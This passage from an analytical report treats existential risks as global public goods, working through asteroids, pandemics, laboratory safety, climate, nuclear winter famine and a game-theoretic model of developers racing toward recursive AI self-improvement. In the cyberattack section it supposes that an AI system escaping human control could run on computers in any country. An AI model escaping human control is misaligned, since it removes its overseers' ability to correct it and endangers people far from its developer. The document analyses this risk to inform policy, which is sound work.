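| Beneficial AI systems | Useful AI that serves everyone | No, because a provider can turn customers away |

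Only the absence of a worldwide disaster passes both tests without conditions. The others may be worth having, and some would help to prevent a disaster, but a government could support one at the expense of another. Giving every country powerful chips and models would spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities, and someone mainly worried about catastrophe might want to slow that spread. A resolution that calls on states to support "AI safety as a global public good" could therefore justify either policy.

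### Capability against defence

The third objection is that a shortage of money for safety is the wrong diagnosis. Paying for a lighthouse makes sense partly because the number of rocks is fixed, whereas companies and governments keep adding to the dangers of AI and biotechnology because they expect profit or military advantage. Cremer and Kemp complained that well-known books on existential risk treat dangerous technologies as inevitable and seldom examine who gains from building them. They noted that Ord, who considers AI the largest risk, recommended research into aligning it rather than delaying or stopping its development.

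Leigh's model of extinction risk, from his Australian Treasury lecture, makes this objection more precise. Extra effort to reduce the risk, M, can change the chance of extinction, π, through dangerous capability (A) or defensive capacity (D):

dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D × ∂D/∂M).

The first term is the reduction in risk from restraining capability, and the second is the reduction from strengthening defence. In AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and D includes alignment research, monitoring and institutions willing to slow a release. In biology, cheaper DNA synthesis adds to A, while better diagnostics and vaccines add to D. Leigh's main worry was that A would grow much faster than D, because developers profit more from capability than from safety.

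He didn't specify how A and D combine. In an invented example, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent multiplied by A/D, and A and D both start at 100. Capability then grows by 30 per cent a year and defence by 10 per cent.

| Policy | A after ten years | D after ten years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 1,379 | 259 | 0.53% |
| Double defence at the start | 1,379 | 519 | 0.27% |
| Double defence through research that also raises capability by half | 2,068 | 519 | 0.40% |
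| Slow the growth of capability to 10 per cent a year | 259 | 259 | 0.10% |

Doubling defence halves the risk at every later date, but the risk keeps rising, so this only postpones each level of danger by a little over four years. Slowing capability to the pace of defence keeps the risk at its starting level. The third policy combines this objection with the previous one. Leigh assumed that effort to reduce risk would restrain capability, but some safety research increases capability, which makes the first term of his equation positive and cancels part of the benefit.

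The growth rates in this example are made up, and different ones could make funding look much better. If funding made defence grow as fast as capability, the risk would stop rising even without any restraint. Leigh also cited work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who showed that faster economic growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

The record of bioterrorism still gives some reason to worry about capability. One search that Leigh cited found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. Attackers had tried repeatedly, and he concluded that a lack of capability held them back. If he is right, that lack of capability has protected the world without any government paying for it, and the protection may disappear as the technology gets cheaper.

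Governments can sometimes show restraint over weapons. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, and a 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of weather modification. Cremer and Kemp thought the ban had curtailed further research. A state that expects AI to decide its next war would find AI much harder to give up, so this precedent supports only the claim that governments don't build every weapon they could.

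The reply is that restraint is itself a public good. A company that holds back a dangerous model makes everyone safer, but it alone loses the sales, and its competitors may take its customers. Calling the danger a side effect of private profit and calling its reduction a public good both describe the same gap between what an actor gives up and what everyone gains. Leigh used both descriptions and called the survival of the species a global public good. How hard it is for rivals to hold back together depends on what each would gain by going ahead alone, which varies between hazards.

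Money can also pay for some restraint, such as screening DNA orders and securing laboratories, which limits dangerous capability. Nobody profits from hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, so there is little to fund against them except defence.

### What survives the objections

Even if people disagree about the future, the public-good analysis still applies to the survival of people now alive, though not automatically to preventing every outcome that Bostrom would call a catastrophe. For example, someone who asks other countries to help prevent a technological plateau first has to persuade them that a plateau would be bad.

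Although the tools are private, countries have the same reason to free ride as before, because a country that contributes nothing still enjoys the lower risk. But it no longer follows that governments should share everything that makes AI safer, since each could contribute by using its own methods at home.

Rivalry and private gain change what counts as a contribution. A country that spends nothing on safety but builds nothing dangerous may do more for the rest of the world than one that funds a large safety programme while spending much more on the race for capability.

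## Whose effort decides the outcome, hazard by hazard

How much a country can do about an existential risk depends on whether the outcome is decided by the best single effort, the combined effort, the weakest effort or mutual restraint. Few hazards follow one of these rules exactly, because rockets can miss, laboratories can have accidents, and one country may be able to handle part of a hazard while the rest requires everyone.

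### Asteroids

In his Resources commentary, Barrett imagined a doomsday asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. He thought a single country would gain from deflecting it even if it paid the whole cost, so the only real limit would be what engineers could do.

The search for large asteroids fits his argument. Near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across could threaten civilisation, and the United States went looking for them without first getting other countries to share the cost. By 2010 NASA had met a goal of finding 90 per cent of them, according to I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*. Some danger remains because the catalogue is unfinished. Comets can also arrive from the outer solar system with very little warning, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

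Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By April 2025 it had found about 45 per cent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and its planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. An asteroid of this size could devastate a region but not the world. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so a random strike would probably miss it. This gives the country a weaker interest of its own in finding these objects.

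It is paying for the search anyway. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope with a budget of about $1.6 billion, should launch by June 2028 and reach the 90 per cent goal within 10 to 12 years. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* noted that NASA expected planetary defence funding to drop sharply after fiscal year 2027 and had planned no further search or deflection missions.

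Early detection matters because a spacecraft can only nudge an asteroid. If we treat the drift as a straight line, a nudge of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 7,900 kilometres in 25 years, which is more than the Earth's radius, but only about 300 kilometres in one year. Astronomers have correctly predicted 13 impacts so far. Global Times' *Chinese-led research team identifies fastest-rotating near-Earth asteroid, advancing early-warning capabilities* (2026) gives the warning times as 2 to 21 hours. Nobody could have deflected the asteroids in that time, but all 13 were only metres across.

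NASA has tested one method of deflection, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. In 2022 its DART mission hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circled a larger one every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and shortened that orbit by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted. In November 2026 the European Space Agency reported that its Hera probe had found a crater across the asteroid's entire width, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders surround the pair (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density would have about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so a similar impact would change its speed far less.

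China may soon have the capability too. *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) reports that China is studying a test on an asteroid about 30 metres wide. *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (Ling, 2026) gives the impact speed as 9 kilometres per second, nearly 50 per cent higher than DART's. The spacecraft could launch before 2030, though the target is still provisional, according to *China plans to fire a projectile at Mach 26 at an object* (OKDIARIO, 2026).

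Under a strict single-best-effort rule, a second capable country would add nothing. It does add something if missions can fail. Suppose three space agencies each send a mission with a 60 per cent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 93.6 per cent.

If a fourth country sends a mission with a 5 per cent chance, the total rises to 93.9 per cent, a gain of 0.3 percentage points. Even a fourth mission as good as the others would add less than 4 points. A country without a serious space programme therefore has almost no share in the ability to deflect an asteroid, and it would waste money building a poor rocket.

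The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the three agencies would fail independently. If all three misjudge how the asteroid will respond to an impact, they could all fail. A country that helps measure what asteroids are made of might then do more good than one that adds a fourth mission. Germany paid about 130 million euros towards Hera, roughly 37 per cent of the cost, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), and Japan supplied a thermal camera.

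Detecting asteroids is closer to an aggregate effort, since telescopes in different places can watch different parts of the sky, and repeated measurements make a predicted orbit more accurate. Observatories all over the world send their sightings to one centre. NASA has deep-space antennas in California, Spain and Australia, and uses some of them for asteroid radar. A country can contribute a modest telescope or a suitable desert site for instruments.

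Other countries would want a larger say if the country deflecting an asteroid planned to use a nuclear explosion, which is one of the untested options. Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* argues that any such programme would severely challenge legal restrictions meant to keep nuclear weapons in check on Earth. One country could still deflect the asteroid alone, but only by weakening restrictions that protect everyone from nuclear weapons.

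### Smallpox

The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett wrote in Resources that the disease would still be with us if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around them. The success of other countries' earlier work therefore depended on a few people in one of the world's poorest states.

Somalia had a government that could help eradicate smallpox, but that government fell in 1991. Writing soon after the Bali climate talks of December 2007, Barrett thought the world would probably fail if it had to eradicate smallpox again. He pointed to polio, which persisted in places such as the Afghan-Pakistani border region.

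In a case like this, every affected country has a share in the capability, but some can't use theirs without help. A rich country that has already eliminated the disease at home gains nothing by improving its own clinics further, but it may gain a great deal by paying for vaccinators abroad. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett extended this point, suggesting that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good because a failed state can be the weak link in many joint efforts.

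Eradication is in one respect easier than most weakest-link problems. Each country has good reason to finish the job if the others do. Once all have finished, most of the effort can stop, though some must continue as long as laboratories keep the virus. In 1978, a year after the Somali case, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England caught the disease and died.

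### Laboratories and DNA orders

Laboratory safety must be maintained indefinitely, and small chances of failure add up across many countries. Suppose a single escape of an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe, and each of 190 countries has a certain chance of preventing an escape over a given period. If their failures are independent, the chance that every country prevents an escape is the product of those chances.

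| How reliable the 190 countries are | Chance that no escape happens anywhere |
|---|---|
| All 99% | 15% |
| All 99.9% | 83% |
| 189 at 99.9%, one at 50% | 41% |

A strict weakest-link rule would give 99 per cent in the top row, because the least reliable country is 99 per cent reliable. The true figure is far lower because each of the 190 countries adds its own chance of failure. In the bottom row, one careless country halves the world's chance of avoiding an escape. Bringing that country up to the standard of the rest would raise the chance back to 83 per cent, while making one of the careful countries perfect would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

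One country's precautions also reduce the risk more when other countries are careful. If a country raises its chance of preventing any laboratory escape from 98 to 99 per cent, the chance of no escape anywhere rises by about 0.8 percentage points when the other 189 countries are each at 99.9 per cent, but by only 0.15 points when they are each at 99 per cent. By contrast, an extra asteroid mission adds less when others are already likely to succeed. A government that hears about lax laboratories abroad may therefore have less reason to be strict at home, at least for pathogens so dangerous that one escape is enough for catastrophe. Two outbreaks of an ordinary pathogen are worse than one, so preventing an escape is worthwhile however careless other countries are.

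The calculation treats countries as equal, but almost half of the known Biosafety Level 3 laboratories are in the United States. If every such laboratory were equally safe, almost half of the escapes would happen there, so the country that could reduce the risk most may be a rich one with good rules and many laboratories. A country with no dangerous laboratories is perfectly reliable without spending anything, and it contributes by not opening one that it can't run safely.

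An escape also doesn't have to become a pandemic. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, a 2016 post by a research group, classes preventing new diseases as a weakest-link good but suppressing an outbreak at its source as a single-best-effort good. So a skilled team from one country could make up for another's mistake, though it would still need the country where the outbreak began to report it promptly and let the team in.

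Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a weakest-link problem, made harder because customers choose their supplier. If nine out of ten suppliers check their orders and a malicious customer picks a supplier at random, screening catches the order at most 90 per cent of the time. If the customer can find out which supplier doesn't check, screening may catch nothing. So voluntary screening by the biggest companies gives much less protection than one would expect from their market share, though it is useful against careless or ignorant buyers.

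A country with suppliers can require them to screen, and a country without any can still help, at little cost, by telling its universities and companies to buy only from suppliers that do. The rule for buyers wouldn't stop a criminal, but if enough countries adopted it, a supplier that refused to screen would lose most of its honest customers.

### Extreme climate change

Climate change depends on the total amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, so each country's capacity to limit it is roughly proportional to its share of emissions. At the time of Barrett's commentary, neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem, though China's share has grown since. In his review of Barrett, Anomaly named Monaco and Montenegro as countries too small to have a significant effect.

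A group of small emitters can still matter. If 100 countries each produce 0.25 per cent of the world's emissions, together they produce as much as one country with 25 per cent. If one of them halves its emissions, the world total falls by 0.125 per cent, which no instrument would detect, but if all 100 do, it falls by 12.5 per cent. Deflecting an asteroid is different, because 100 countries with no usable rockets are no more able to do it than one such country.

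The existential risk from climate change comes from warming far beyond what most people expect, perhaps because it passes a threshold and begins to feed on itself. Nobody knows exactly where such a threshold would lie, so each tonne of greenhouse gas adds a little to the chance of crossing it, wherever it is emitted. Reducing the chance of disaster therefore still depends on aggregate effort, even if the disaster itself would be sudden.

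Countries with low emissions also affect how well other countries' policies work. Barrett warned that if only a few countries cut emissions, industries that burn a lot of fuel would probably move to the rest. A small country can help by adopting similar rules before those factories arrive, which is usually easier than closing them later.

He also wrote that no single huge project could solve climate change. Spraying reflective particles to cool the planet comes closest to an exception, and AI Impacts lists such geoengineering as a single best effort. But spraying leaves the greenhouse gases in the air, and one country could start it against the wishes of others. With geoengineering, outsiders may care less about finding someone willing to act than about stopping someone from acting too soon.

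### Nuclear war

Preventing nuclear war requires restraint from the nine states that have the weapons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war in any year. The chance that none of them does so in a century is

0.9999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 91.4 per cent,

because nine states have to get through 100 years each. If one of the nine becomes ten times as dangerous, the figure falls to about 83.5 per cent. An unstable state with a small arsenal can therefore account for more of the risk than a stable one with thousands of warheads, although a war between the largest arsenals would do far more damage.

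Countries without nuclear weapons contribute mainly by not building them. On the same assumptions, a tenth nuclear-armed state would lower the chance of a peaceful century to 90.5 per cent, so each country that could build the bomb but doesn't keeps that chance almost a percentage point higher. This probably understates the effect, since a new arsenal can also make neighbouring countries more nervous or lead them to build their own.

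Refraining from using nuclear weapons is a very different sacrifice from not owning them. A state that fires first against a nuclear-armed enemy can expect to be hit in return, so restraint is usually in its own interest. A state that gives up its weapons loses the protection of being able to retaliate, and AI Impacts noted that many countries have strong incentives to keep a deterrent despite the expense. It also classed securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. Even a country with a research reactor and no interest in weapons has a share in securing them, because a thief needs to find only one poorly guarded store.

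### Self-improving AI

AI developers may also have to refrain from something, such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one still. They disagree about how dangerous this would be. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and AI, asked if two rivals deciding whether to start such a process face a prisoners' dilemma, as people often assume.

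In his model, each player either starts a project or holds back. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players, so r measures the danger in units of the benefit. Conitzer considered two extremes. Either the risks add up, so that two projects do twice the expected damage of one, or a second project adds no expected damage. The table gives the payoff to one player. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

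| | Risks add up: rival starts | Risks add up: rival holds back | Risks don't add up: rival starts | Risks don't add up: rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 | −r | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does. A player should therefore start if r is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above 1/2, this is less than the 0 each would get if both held back. So the game is a prisoners' dilemma only for r between 1/2 and 1.

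Conitzer worked through three values of r. At r = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At r = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2, although both would prefer that neither had started. At r = 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2 and also harms the rival, so neither has a reason to start.

The result changes when a second racer adds no further risk. If the rival has already started, a player gains 1 by joining in. If the rival holds back, a player does better to hold back too, as long as r is above 1. Both racing and both holding back are then equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone. At r = 3/2, each player loses 1/2 if both race and nothing if both hold back.

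Conitzer compared this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living alone. But if one is going to light candles anyway, whether the house burns no longer depends on the other, who might as well enjoy some too. He thought they could fall into this by habit if they had always lit tiny candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press ahead with self-improvement because they have always done so with less dangerous work.

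He thought the truth probably lay between the extremes, and his model extends easily to that case. Let k be the extra damage from a second project as a fraction of the damage from the first, so that two projects together do (1 + k)r of damage to each player.

| Extra damage from a second project | Both start and both gain | Prisoners' dilemma | Both racing and restraint are equilibria | Holding back is always better |
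|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (risks add up) | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| k = 1/2 | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| k = 0 (risks don't add up) | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

The value of k depends on where the danger comes from. If each project might go wrong through its own mistakes, a second project adds almost as much risk as the first, and k is close to 1. If the danger comes from the technology itself, for example because no one can control any system of this kind, a second project adds little risk, and k is close to 0. The argument that a rival will do it anyway is much stronger when k is low.

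A rough calculation suggests how large r might be for a government. By the earlier estimate, a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction costs a country the size of the United States $340 billion. If self-improving AI would bring that country $10 trillion, r is 1 at a risk of about 3 in 1,000 and 34 at a risk of 10 per cent. A government that believed such figures would not start alone. A government that did start would probably doubt them or expect its rival to start. A company's r could be much lower, since it keeps the profits and most of the people it endangers are strangers to it.

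A player who holds back while the rival starts may also suffer an extra loss, perhaps in military strength. If that loss is 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria for r between 1 and 2, even when the risks are additive. Governments often talk about AI in similar terms.

How outsiders can help differs between these cases. In the prisoners' dilemma at r = 3/4, each player does better by 1/4 if it starts, whatever its rival does. Other countries could make restraint the better choice for both players by closing their markets to anyone who starts or withholding equipment, provided this took away more than a quarter of the benefit.

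When the risks don't add up, a player who is certain that the rival will start would hold back only if the penalty for starting were larger than the whole benefit. It is easier to reassure the player that the rival might hold back too. At r = 3/2, starting brings a certain loss of 1/2, while holding back brings an expected loss of 3/2 times the chance that the rival starts, so holding back is better if that chance is below a third. At r = 10, holding back is better if the chance is below 90 per cent. A country that both rivals trusted could therefore do a lot of good with inspections that were far from perfect.

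The model assumes that its two players agree on r, but in reality one developer may think self-improvement nearly harmless and start regardless. If the risks aren't additive, even a frightened rival then has a reason to follow. There may also be no moment when anyone decides to start, because AI already does part of the work of building new models. Conitzer suggested that people could create such a moment by agreeing on a clear red line.

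His larger worry was that nobody understands the danger well enough to put a value on r. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting would be reasonable. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thought the proposals differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. The thresholds still help us see which argument someone is making, but we can't use them to determine which game the companies are playing.

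### Hazards that mix types

People also disagree about which type AI belongs to. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* groups it with biotechnology and nanotechnology as a possible weakest-link risk, because one uncooperative country could endanger everyone. AI Impacts lists knowledge as a single-best-effort good, which suggests a method for controlling advanced AI would be one too, if whoever found it shared it. Conitzer's game is about restraint. Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI misuse looks more like an aggregate-effort good.

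Each description fits part of the problem, and whom people expect to act depends on which part they think is most urgent. Those who think the missing piece is a technical discovery will look to a few research groups, while those who fear a reckless developer will want every country with enough computing power to be watchful. Whose effort matters can also change as other developers catch up with the leaders, because safety then depends on the least careful of a much larger group.

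| Hazard | Supply type | Who has most of the capability | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Single best effort for deflection, aggregate effort for detection | A few space agencies | Telescopes, radar sites and money for research |
| Natural disease, such as smallpox | Weakest link | Every country where the disease spreads | Money and staff for countries that can't finish alone |
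| Engineered pandemics | Mostly weakest link, with a single best effort to suppress an outbreak | Countries with dangerous laboratories or DNA suppliers | Buying only from suppliers that screen, and reporting outbreaks early |
| Extreme climate change | Aggregate effort, with geoengineering as a single best effort that may call for restraint | Every country, roughly in proportion to its emissions | Joint cuts, and rules that keep polluting industries from moving in |
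| Nuclear war | Mutual restraint, with weakest-link security for nuclear materials | Nine nuclear-armed states | Not acquiring weapons, and guarding materials |
| Advanced AI | Disputed: mutual restraint, weakest link or single best effort, with aggregate effort for defences | Leading developers and their governments, for now | Inspections, conditions on trade, and defences at home |

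## How a catastrophe reaches countries far from its source

A catastrophe can harm countries that had no say in whether it happened. Economists call this kind of effect a spillover. Stauffer and colleagues noted that flows of goods, people, money and information have tied the world together since the 1950s, and that a hazard that interrupts any of these flows can start a cascade of failures. Pandemics spread through the movement of people, and cyberattacks spread through the flow of information. Nuclear war would also cause harm through the atmosphere, which carries soot even to countries that don't trade with anyone. Researchers have traced this atmospheric route in more detail than any other.

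### Soot, sunlight and temperature

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once. If there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, particles in the lower atmosphere settle or wash out fairly quickly, while those in the stratosphere can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world. The surface below becomes darker, colder and drier.

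*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) argues that nuclear war would cause a global famine. Much of the argument rests on a 2022 study in which Xia, Robock and eight colleagues estimated how soot from such a war would affect each country's food supply. They simulated six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war of the United States and its allies against Russia. A climate model gave the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. A crop model then estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimated the catch at sea.

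The average temperature over cropland fell by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 million tonnes. The cold was worst within two years and lasted more than ten. The smallest war cut the calories from these crops by 7 per cent over the first five years, which would be the biggest drop since UN records began in 1961. The largest war cut them by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

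### Harvests, export bans and hunger

To estimate hunger from harvests, Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that international food trade would stop, and that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people instead. They also assumed that each country would give as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and give the rest no food.

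| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 250, more powerful | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 250, more powerful still | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
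| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States, allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest war would leave about 80 per cent of people without food, based on the study's 2010 population figure of 6.7 billion. In every row, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the weapons kill directly.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that trade stops. With 2010 harvests and no war, an end to trade would have left about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without food. That is more people than would go without food in the smallest war, where people eat some of the animals' grain and the world has 13.5 per cent more calories available than in 2010. Most of the hunger in that war comes from food staying in the countries that grew it. Even after 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people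 shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals. After 150 million tonnes, the harvest would be too small to feed everyone, however it was shared.

A government that expects a bad harvest has reason to ban food exports, and each ban raises prices and gives other governments a stronger reason to do the same. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a UN panel, Jehn (2026) identified similar behaviour on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. The world stores only about nine months' food, so importing countries wouldn't have long to find other suppliers. A complete end to trade is still an extreme assumption. Jehn, who wrote with help from ALLFED, a group that develops emergency foods, cited research in which trade continues, farmers adapt quickly and many or even all of the famine deaths could be prevented. He also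 cited work that found severe disruption to trade after even a small nuclear war.

Countries far from the fighting can lose more food than the countries at war. If a nuclear war between India and Pakistan sent 27 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the food available would fall by 60 per cent in China, 81 per cent in Russia and 33 per cent in the United States. It would rise by 3 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Pakistan, because people would eat grain otherwise fed to animals and farms nearer the equator can cool more before their crops suffer. These figures leave out the severe destruction the war would cause in India and Pakistan.

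In the largest nuclear war, the United States and Russia would lose about 99 per cent of their food, not counting any damage to farms or roads. Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that some scientists call this "self-assured destruction", because a country could launch a perfectly successful first strike and then starve. If they are right, the nuclear powers have a selfish reason for restraint even against an enemy that cannot retaliate.

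The 2022 study left out problems that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Jehn cited an estimate that losing such supplies could cut production by up to 70 per cent, and part of that loss would add to the damage from the cold. Robock and colleagues added that sea ice could close some ports. The study also left out measures that would help, such as hardier crops and emergency foods. Even the largest famine in the study leaves survivors, so it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

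### The dispute over soot

Most researchers agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, 2026) cites four climate models that all show more than a decade of cooling after 5 million tonnes of soot enter the stratosphere. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach that height.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war and found much less soot at high altitude. Robock and others objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, that the wind was too strong for a firestorm, that the model left out the heat released when water vapour condenses, and that the simulation ended too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran further simulations with different amounts of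 fuel and said that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was below the maximum for a firestorm. They accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work. It could matter a great deal, since a 2022 study cited by Jehn found that this heat helps carry soot into the stratosphere.

Ross observed that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while critics of that view tend to work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. This divide is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how well a modern city burns. Jehn criticized both sides, because outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and many of the studies that predict famine come from a small group and use the same climate simulations. He found soot estimates that ranged from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

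The table shows roughly how much this matters. If the largest war produced only a tenth of the expected soot, or 15 million tonnes, it would still be close to the row in which 926 million people have no food. The soot estimate would have to be about 30 times too high for the largest war to match the first row. If almost no soot reached the stratosphere, distant countries would still lose trade with the countries at war, but their summers would not turn cold.

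### Newer assessments

The National Academies' committee reviewed the evidence in 2025 without running any models. It found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the chain, in the fires and in how people would respond. It proposed that future studies consider smaller wars, with at most 2,000 warheads and a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. Xia and colleagues assumed more than twice as many warheads. Their 150-million-tonne case therefore looks like a severe version of a large war, though the committee didn't say how much soot its own largest war would produce.

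In 2026, Robock and colleagues raised the estimated toll of the largest war to about 6 billion, using somewhat different assumptions about food. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025) used another crop model in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* and found that maize production would fall by 7 per cent after the smallest war and 80 per cent after the largest, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Their results agree well with the 2022 study, but both studies assume similar amounts of soot, so the agreement can't settle the dispute about fires.

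Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian climate model to simulate the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. They also found lasting cooling, but the land briefly warmed in the first northern summer. Robock, who reviewed the paper, asked why the soot disappeared so much faster than in earlier work, and a second reviewer doubted that three runs per scenario were enough to establish the result.

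Soot also damages the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smallest war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years and up to 75,000 over a century. Famine would kill far more people, but many of the skin cancer deaths would also be in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

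A UN scientific panel is due to publish the next major assessment of the effects of nuclear war in 2027. Its 21 experts, listed in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, will examine the effects on climate, health, farming and economies from the first days to decades later. The UN last published such a study in 1988. Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, complained that the old study left out how even a limited war would cascade through today's connected economy. Ireland and New Zealand, neither of which has nuclear weapons, sponsored the resolution that created the panel and have helped to pay for its work.

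### Three faster routes

A **pandemic** can reach another continent in a day, often before anyone has noticed the outbreak. Closing the border usually buys weeks. Suppose cases at the source double every five days and infected travellers increase at the same rate. A country that cuts arrivals by 90 per cent will receive as many infected travellers as before once there are ten times as many cases, which takes

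log₂(10) × 5 ≈ 17 days.

Cutting travel by 99 per cent delays a disease's arrival by about 33 days. Only a country that stops or quarantines every arriving traveller can hope to keep the disease out altogether, which is much easier for an island.

Tests and protective equipment would probably run out first, as they did in many rich countries in early 2020, and then hospital beds. Stauffer and colleagues put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 0.1 per cent of the world's population, while a common threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 per cent. In a pandemic that deadly, power and water supplies might fail next, because frightened workers would stay at home.

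A **large volcanic eruption** cools the planet with sulphur instead of soot, and farmers have more time before their crops fail. Tambora in Indonesia erupted in April 1815, and the cold ruined New England's crops in the summer of 1816, forcing farmers there to sell livestock they couldn't feed. A distant country might therefore have a few months to a year, depending on when its next crop is due. Farms already near the cold limit for their crops would fail first. Sundaram and Mani cited a 2025 study that rated the existential potential of eruptions as low, and that of pandemics, nuclear war and AI as more uncertain.

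If an eruption or a war closes trade routes, a country can keep using imported goods only until its stocks run out. A country with 60 days of fuel can make it last 120 days by immediately halving its use. In a farming country, fuel is likely to run short before food, but food will run short too, because tractors and lorries need diesel. Jehn listed studies showing that New Zealand depends on imports for both farm fuel and medicines. People with diabetes there could be in danger while the country still had plenty of food.

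Distance does not protect a country from **cyberattacks or AI**. In June 2017, malware that first spread through Ukrainian accounting software crippled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk, and port terminals on several continents stopped work within about a day. A larger attack that cut off electricity would stop payments, refrigeration and water pumps within hours or days. An AI system that escaped human control could perhaps run on suitable computers in any country, so a government far from the developer might learn of the problem only when its own systems failed. It would then have to rely on preparations it had already made, such as manual controls for its power stations.

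### What distant countries can supply

Australia does unusually well in the 2022 study. Without trade, wheat provides almost half its calories, and the simulated wheat harvest there falls only a little or even rises, since cooler weather suits the crop. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expected both to receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

If Australia could spare 20 million tonnes of wheat a year for export, at about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, it could keep about 97 million people abroad alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day. This is almost two-fifths of those without food after the smallest war, but less than 2 per cent of those without food after the largest. One distant country's surplus could therefore greatly reduce a small famine, provided that ships were running and the government allowed the exports.

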